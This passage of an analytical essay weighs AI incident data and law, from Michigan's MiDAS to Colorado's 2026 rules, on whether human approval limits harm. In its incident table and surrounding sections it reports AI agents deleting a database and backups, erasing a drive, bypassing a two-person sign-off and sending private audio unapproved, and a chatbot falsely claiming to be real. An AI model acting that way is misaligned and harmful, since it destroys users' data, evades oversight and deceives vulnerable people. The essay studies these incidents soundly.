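The registry has a separate category for events in which a person acted on an AI system's output, which is close to an advisory deployment. Of these 36 records, 31 (86%) involved harm, compared with 33% of records in which the system acted. Bad advice seldom becomes news unless someone follows it and suffers, so this difference does not show that advice is more dangerous than action. Without the research reports, 78 of the 94 events in which a generative system acted (83%) involved harm, almost the same share as for advice. The registry also excludes conventional software that scores people or decides their eligibility,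 so it omits most risk scores used by public agencies.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 453 of its 695 failures (65.2%) as low autonomy and 242 (34.8%) as high. Deaths occur in both groups. In one low-autonomy case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address, and he died trying to get there. In a high-autonomy case, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of his fatal 37-minute trip.

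The paper has no severity scale and draws no inference from the sizes of the groups. Its high- and low-autonomy groups also don't separate advisory deployments from systems that act without approval. The high-autonomy group includes cases in which the user only approves what an agent proposes, although these are formally advisory deployments. The low-autonomy group includes an Alexa speaker that sent a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees without anyone's approval.

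### Severity scores without autonomy labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database for ten kinds of harm, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 scored 1 and ten scored 5. The fields the paper describes include neither the system's autonomy nor whether anyone reviewed its output.

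Researchers could combine these scores with the autonomy labels that CSET's annotators gave to part of the same database, but the overlap may be too small to help. CSET's chart of economic sectors in the AI Incident Database contains only 174 labels, while MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. If about 174 incidents had both a score and an autonomy label, and one in twenty was severe, researchers would have only about nine severe incidents to divide among three levels of autonomy.

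A language model assigns the tracker's scores from public reports. MIT says that these scores match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' scores match each other, but advises users to treat patterns as indicative. Some scores look questionable. For example, a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers scores 2 for direct physical harm, though it appears to be the one in which an Amazon robot punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition.

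Random scoring errors would mainly make a real pattern harder to detect, but systematic errors could create a false one. A journalist may describe a machine acting alone in more alarming terms than a clerk following a bad score. If one model rates both autonomy and severity from that article, the wording can raise both ratings. To avoid this, one group of raters could score the harm using an account that omits how the decision was made, while another group rates autonomy.

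How severe incidents appear also depends on the measure used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of incidents with autonomous vehicles were rated negligible or minor, but those ratings measured impact on national security. A fatal car crash can rate low on such a scale, so the figure does not show that highly autonomous systems do little harm. The paper recommends scales designed for injuries.

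### What the press leaves out

All these collections depend heavily on what becomes public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. News-based databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events relative to slow or widely spread harms.

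This probably biases the comparison towards the barrier view. A deleted database makes a good news story, while a benefit wrongly refused on the basis of a score may leave no public trace. But the opposite can happen. A lawyer's invented citation is recorded in a published ruling, whereas a company whose agent damages its own files can keep quiet about it.

Counting entries also hides scale. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some described many users at once.

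An even greater obstacle is that the collections rarely record what the human reviewer did. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to identify incidents in which people trusted AI without adequate verification. These instructions come close to labeling adoption without review, but they also cover cases where an AI system was the sole decision-maker. A "yes" could therefore indicate either effective autonomy, where a person approved the output carelessly, or formal autonomy, where no one had to approve it.

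Even records from a single product can be misleading. In Anthropic's approval study, serious harm that nobody had requested was more common in flagged sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in flagged sessions without it (2.4%), but the users and tasks may have differed between the two groups.

### Michigan's fraud findings

A comparison within one system avoids some of these problems. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The software issued some findings of fraud with no staff involved, while staff took some part in others. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the money and could owe a penalty of up to four times that amount.

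The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reported that about 93% were wrong. A wider review found errors in 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement, according to Robert Charette's 2018 account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

If both groups of cases started with the same share of false accusations, and staff rejected no true ones, then staff caught about 86% of the false accusations, more than the half suggested by the drop from 85% to 44%. Of every 100 accusations, 85 would have been false and 15 true. For false accusations to make up 44% of the findings, staff must have let through only about 12 of them (12 of 27 findings). Using the first review's 93% instead of 85% gives a catch rate of about 94%.

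These catch rates are among the highest in the evidence, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. Staff may have handled cases that had stronger evidence from the start, or cases in which the person had answered the agency's questions. "Some human involvement" also doesn't mean that someone examined the finding. Without knowing how the agency divided the cases, nobody can separate the effect of the staff from that of case selection.

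About 9,900 findings were wrong even though staff were involved. The penalties were the same whether or not a person had taken part, so a false finding did comparable damage in both cases. The share of findings that were false did differ. If human review caused the difference, MiDAS would support the barrier view about how many failures occur, but not about how much harm each one does.

### The dispute over Lavender

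A system that formally only gave advice may also have contributed to deaths in war. In April 2024, the Israel-based news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him the military had used it in Gaza to mark suspected militants as possible bombing targets. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage. An officer still had to approve each target, but one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

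According to the investigation, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked as a militant. By this account, officers did look at something besides the system's output, but it had little bearing on the question they were supposed to decide.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

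If the officers' account is right, Lavender is a serious counterexample to the idea that requiring approval keeps harm low, but if the military's is right, it is not a case of adoption without review. The public evidence does not settle which is true, so the case can show how severe such a failure could be but not how often such failures occur.

Much of the reported severity also came from commanders' decisions rather than from Lavender. The sources said commanders had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant, a claim the military also disputed. A more careful identity check would not have protected those civilians if the target really was a militant.

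### What else makes a failure severe

The harm from a repeated fault depends on how many wrong outputs the system produces each day, how many days pass before someone stops it, how much harm each output does, and how much of that harm people can undo. Removing approval mostly affects the number of wrong outputs per day. It can also affect how long the fault continues, since a person who handles the outputs may notice the fault.

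The number of false findings MiDAS produced depended heavily on how long it ran. The system issued automatic findings for about 22 months. At an error rate of 85%, more than 34,000 were false, or about 1,550 a month if the pace was even. If the agency had stopped after three months, there would have been about 4,700. Appeals could have revealed the fault sooner, but the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer used, so those people learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds.

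*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* contains examples of each of these problems at both of its levels of autonomy.

| What made the failure worse | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People could not fully undo it | A false and defamatory answer from Microsoft's Copilot returned three days after its removal | A Google coding agent erased a whole drive partition, and recovery largely failed |
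| It spread widely | Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private | A coding agent from Lovable wrote a faulty access check that went into more than 170 apps |
| It happened too fast to stop | Apple's software announced the result of a darts final before the match | A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
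| A later check failed | Deloitte published a report with invented quotations | Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a two-person sign-off, and a service went down for about 13 hours |

These examples are evidence against ranking severity by autonomy alone, but they don't show that autonomy is irrelevant. The high-autonomy incidents in the paper include harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could reverse. An agent with access to a database can delete it in seconds, whereas a chatbot without access can cause a deletion only if someone acts on its advice. Access may matter more than approval. An agent that acts alone but can write only to a copy of the database is safer than one that can write to the original but needs a tired user to approve every command.

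Organisations also consider whether a decision can be reversed when they choose how much autonomy to allow. They may let software refund a small purchase automatically but require a doctor to approve a dose. This is another reason to compare only decisions with similar stakes.

### A dataset that could settle it

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists what incident reports should contain as an unresolved question. To show how severity relates to autonomy, the most important additions to these reports would be the worst harm that was plausible before the decision, who accepted the output, what they compared it with and how long they spent on it. Reports would also need to include how many people were affected, how long it took someone to stop the fault and whether anyone could repair the damage.

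Journalists can rarely supply these details, but companies often can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and the organisations using their systems can collect comprehensive data about their own incidents, although outsiders cannot analyse what stays internal. Mandatory reporting could help, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's rules leave out many serious harms and don't require authorities to combine and publish the reports. Incident reports would also omit the errors that reviewers caught, which are needed to calculate both c and h.

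A randomised trial would therefore be better than a larger database. An organisation could use one AI system for one kind of decision and randomly assign cases to three groups. In the first group, the output would take effect automatically. In the second, a person would have to approve it with a click. In the third, the person would also have to record a fact from the original file before approving it. The first two groups would differ in formal autonomy. The second and third would have the same formal autonomy but should differ in effective autonomy.

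| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The automatic group does much more harm than both of the others | Barrier view: having to approve is enough |
| The automatic and one-click groups do similar harm, and the third does less | Severity follows effective autonomy |
| Both approval groups do as much harm as the automatic group, or more | Reviewers miss most errors or add new ones |

To protect people, the organisation could hold every decision for a day while independent experts examined a random sample. They would correct any errors and estimate the harm each would have caused, without knowing which group it came from. This would work for refunds or benefit claims, but not for emergency care or military targeting. The results might not carry over to those settings, where reviewers have less time and errors can kill.

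The trial would have to be large, because severe failures are rare. If 10% of failures in the automatic group and 5% in the one-click group were severe, reliably detecting the difference would take about 435 failures in each group. If the system were wrong 2% of the time and one-click reviewers caught 72% of its errors, the experts would have to examine about 22,000 automatic decisions and 78,000 approved ones. If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, about 25,000 approved decisions would be enough, because far more errors would get through.

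## How the law separates a real decision from a signature

Courts and regulators usually judge individual decisions, without a controlled trial or a measure of how often reviewers catch errors. Some rules treat a system's output as only advice whenever a person has the final say, while others require evidence that the person exercised judgement.

### Lighter rules for advice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. An applicant can invoke Article 22 when software alone refuses a loan, but if a clerk signs the refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities rejected that argument where the human review is only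 a formality. They wrote that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that kept the word "solely".

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and public benefits. The duties for these systems do not apply yet. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing only "a preparatory task", such as translating job applications before someone assesses them. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or finances. Most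 of the risk scores described earlier do this, so a human signature would not take them out of the high-risk category.

American law has a similar exemption for medical software. Under a 2016 statute, some programs that advise clinicians are not medical devices, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate them as devices. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. In January 2026, the FDA made its guidance more lenient towards programs that offer a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions generally remains outside the exemption, because the clinician does not have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

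The FDA's condition concerns what clinicians could check but doesn't require them to check it. The physicians in Biro's simulation could read the AI's full drafts but still missed most of the errors.

### Scores that count as decisions

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

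The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

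This comes close to a legal test of effective autonomy because it depends on how lenders use the score in practice, but the court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. That pattern, like any high acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the lenders checked the scores.

The judgment also concerned the company that makes the score, and left open how much the person receiving it has to do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question in April 2023. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber had closed their accounts. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that, on the evidence it had, this human involvement was "not much more than a purely symbolic act".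 Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers.

Uber therefore lost partly because it could not prove what its reviewers had done. Placing the burden of proof on the company seems fair, because a driver has no access to its logs and cannot know whether anyone read the file.

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to inform them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says people take part in these decisions today. If the fine survives, it will give companies a strong financial reason to involve a person in such decisions, but they will have a reason to make that person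 effective only if regulators also examine what the person does.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, is more specific than the law in most places about what a company has to prove. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Its duties begin when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person review each output does not automatically exempt a company.

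Influence is hard to prove from outside, so the Act lets the state's Attorney General create presumptions. On 19 November, the Attorney General adopted rules that contain one. The state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters.

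An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the output, and had "the time reasonably necessary", enough expertise and the authority to conduct their own review. A decision that departed from the output also counts as evidence.

In one official example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by documenting the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

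An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must tell the applicant that it uses such a tool, explain a rejection within 30 days and, on request, provide a "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. The failure doesn't make the decision unlawful. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request for review. Staney adds that the employer normally has 45 days to finish the review and may not use AI to assist in it.

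The Act's definition of meaningful human review is unusually close to what the evidence supports. The reviewer must be trained, know the system's main limitations and have authority to change the decision. They must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". None of the five lawyers in the Kansas case would have met this standard.

But this standard applies only to the review a person can request after being rejected. For the first decision, the employer can still adopt the AI's advice without reviewing it, as long as it sends the notices.

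The Act also leaves out many of the settings where weak checks have done the most harm. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms are exempt for their insurance business. Most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, are also exempt, though they must still tell patients in general terms that they use such technology. A hospital's advice software can therefore avoid FDA regulation because doctors are able to check it, and avoid most of the Colorado Act because HIPAA covers the hospital. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law has said that the Act does not bind state and local governments either. It would therefore not cover a Colorado state agency that used fraud software like Michigan's.

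The start date for enforcement is also uncertain. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explained in late November that the adopted rules would become final only after a formal legal opinion, filing and publication. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court. Under an order in that case, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI may still file.

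### Tests before the decision

California has taken the opposite approach to human review. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from the same day, apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is outside these rules, as Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) also notes.

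This directly rewards a California business for careful review, whereas a Colorado business first has to overcome a presumption. But it also gives a business that rubber-stamps AI advice a reason to claim that its reviewers are careful, and if nobody investigates, that business avoids the notices too.

Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer rejects a claim as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on such a denial, the average for Cigna's PxDx, could hardly have met that standard. But the Act sets no minimum time, so the state would need the insurer's records to check whether the director had complied. The word "solely" is a problem here, as in the GDPR, because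 a doctor who glances at one line of the file has arguably relied on something else too.

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. The evidence that awareness helps is mixed, since teaching Skitka's students about these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 14 also requires two people to verify each match from certain face-recognition systems separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, so having people check separately may matter more than adding a second person.

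### Three hundred rejections in an hour

Suppose a recruiter receives 300 applications, each with a match score from an outside vendor. The recruiter looks at the scores and rejects all 300 within an hour, an average of at most 12 seconds each. If reading an application properly takes two minutes, the recruiter could have read at most 30 of them, so the review rate is no higher than 10%.

| Rule | What a regulator or court would ask | Likely answer |
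|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Was the recruiter's part more than symbolic? | Probably not, so the article applies to most of the rejections |
| SCHUFA judgment | Did the employer draw strongly on the vendor's score? | Apparently, so the vendor may have made an automated decision too |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Does the tool profile applicants? | Yes, so it is high-risk, however careful the recruiter is |
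| Colorado | Did the recruiter see the score, and can the employer prove an independent review? | Yes to the first; almost certainly no to the second |
| California | Did the recruiter analyse the score and other relevant information? | Probably not, so the rules apply if the business is large enough |

The recruiter probably has the authority and expertise that Colorado's rules mention. These are the easiest things for an employer to document, but they would not help much here because the recruiter lacks time and independent information. Even formal authority can be misleading if managers discipline staff who depart from an algorithm, as they allegedly did with nH Predict.

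SCHUFA applies less clearly than the table suggests, because it concerned a credit score and a lender's refusal of a contract. Extending it to a vendor of recruitment software seems natural, but a court could distinguish the two situations, particularly if the employer chose the criteria and the cut-off.

Hiding the scores from the recruiter would not necessarily exempt the employer from the Colorado Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool can also influence a decision by filtering or narrowing what the decision-maker sees. If the software forwarded only the 50 best matches, the recruiter could read all 50 carefully without examining the 250 people it had removed.

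The Colorado employer now has to send 300 explanations. If 30 applicants ask for a human review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer spends ten hours on them. In the same ten hours, it could have spent two minutes reviewing each of the 300 applications before deciding.

If wrongly rejected applicants are no likelier than others to ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer doing 30 reviews afterwards could correct only a tenth of the wrong rejections. Using the same ten hours to read all 300 rejections beforehand would stop 60% of the wrong ones if the recruiter recognised only 60% of errors in two minutes. Wrongly rejected applicants may well be likelier to ask, but they would have to be about six times as likely for the later reviews to do as well. An employer that wanted to save on notices and also make fewer mistakes would do better to spend the ten hours before the decisions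 are made.

It would help if the recruiter wrote down a provisional decision before opening the score. One option in the Attorney General's August proposal would have accepted such a record as evidence against the presumption, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). Under the adopted rules, the record should at least help show an independent review. It would also be far more informative than a note written after the recruiter has seen the score and knows what to justify.

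### What critics say

Business groups objected that the presumption would catch reviewers who had done nothing wrong. In the October draft, the presumption applied only if the decision matched the tool's output. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption every time.

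Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, no longer requires agreement to trigger the presumption. The presumption therefore also covers people who saw the output and rejected it, but they can point to their disagreement in reply. A careful reviewer who agrees still has to produce evidence, but usually has some, such as interview notes. If someone has to bear the burden of proof, the employer can do so more easily than an applicant who suspects a rubber stamp but has no evidence.

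Industry groups also worry about the burden of review. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected in September to how little time there was to build a review function with qualified staff, training, access to primary evidence and documentation. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted a threshold closer to California's. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups instead asked for stronger rules. The burden is real, at ten hours in the example, although much of it comes from decisions that the employer first made too quickly.

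The more damaging criticism is that the rules will produce paperwork without scrutiny. An employer can give recruiters a form stating that they had enough time and considered the whole application, and recruiters can tick it in a second. Employers might also ask staff to override the tool occasionally, whether or not it was wrong, to show their independence.

Some of this evidence is hard to fake. The log would show 300 decisions in an hour regardless of what people wrote on the forms, and lying to an investigator carries risks that staying silent does not, as lawyers sanctioned over invented citations have found. But the log helps only if someone asks for it. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before any action. The legislature assumed the Department of Law would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee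 in the first year and gave it $46,190. With so few staff, the department can examine only a handful of employers closely.

Good records would not be enough either. Colorado's list covers the conditions for a real review and, in the words "independent review", the review itself, but not whether the reviewer can recognise an error. An employer could meet every item even if its recruiters caught only a third of the tool's mistakes.

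Crenshaw also argued that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review decisions. An employer that must send the notices whether or not a recruiter looks at the scores may decide not to pay a recruiter to look at them.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, Colorado's Act covers AI outputs used without meaningful human involvement, so an employer gains no legal advantage by removing a recruiter or by keeping one who spends 12 seconds on each applicant. Only a careful reviewer can exempt the employer from its duties. If a careless recruiter was catching 8% of errors, removing them would increase the errors that take effect by about 9%. Applicants would lose little, and the employer could no longer present the AI's decision as a human one. This partly answers Green's objection that oversight rules make faulty systems acceptable. The objection is harder to answer where having a nominal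 human reviewer exempts the employer.

The danger is greater when reviewers are mediocre than when they are useless. A recruiter who catches half of the errors but keeps poor notes might fail to rebut the presumption, and dismissing that recruiter would double the number of errors that take effect. European law discourages such dismissals more strongly because Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions, whereas Colorado's Act permits them with notice.

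Colorado already requires companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance. An investigator could use those records to run a blind audit like the one suggested for risk scores, in which experienced recruiters decide a random sample of the applications again. From 2028 the Attorney General must report each year on enforcement under the Act, but the required figures cover only the number of actions and cure periods, not how often human review changed a decision or whether the change was right.
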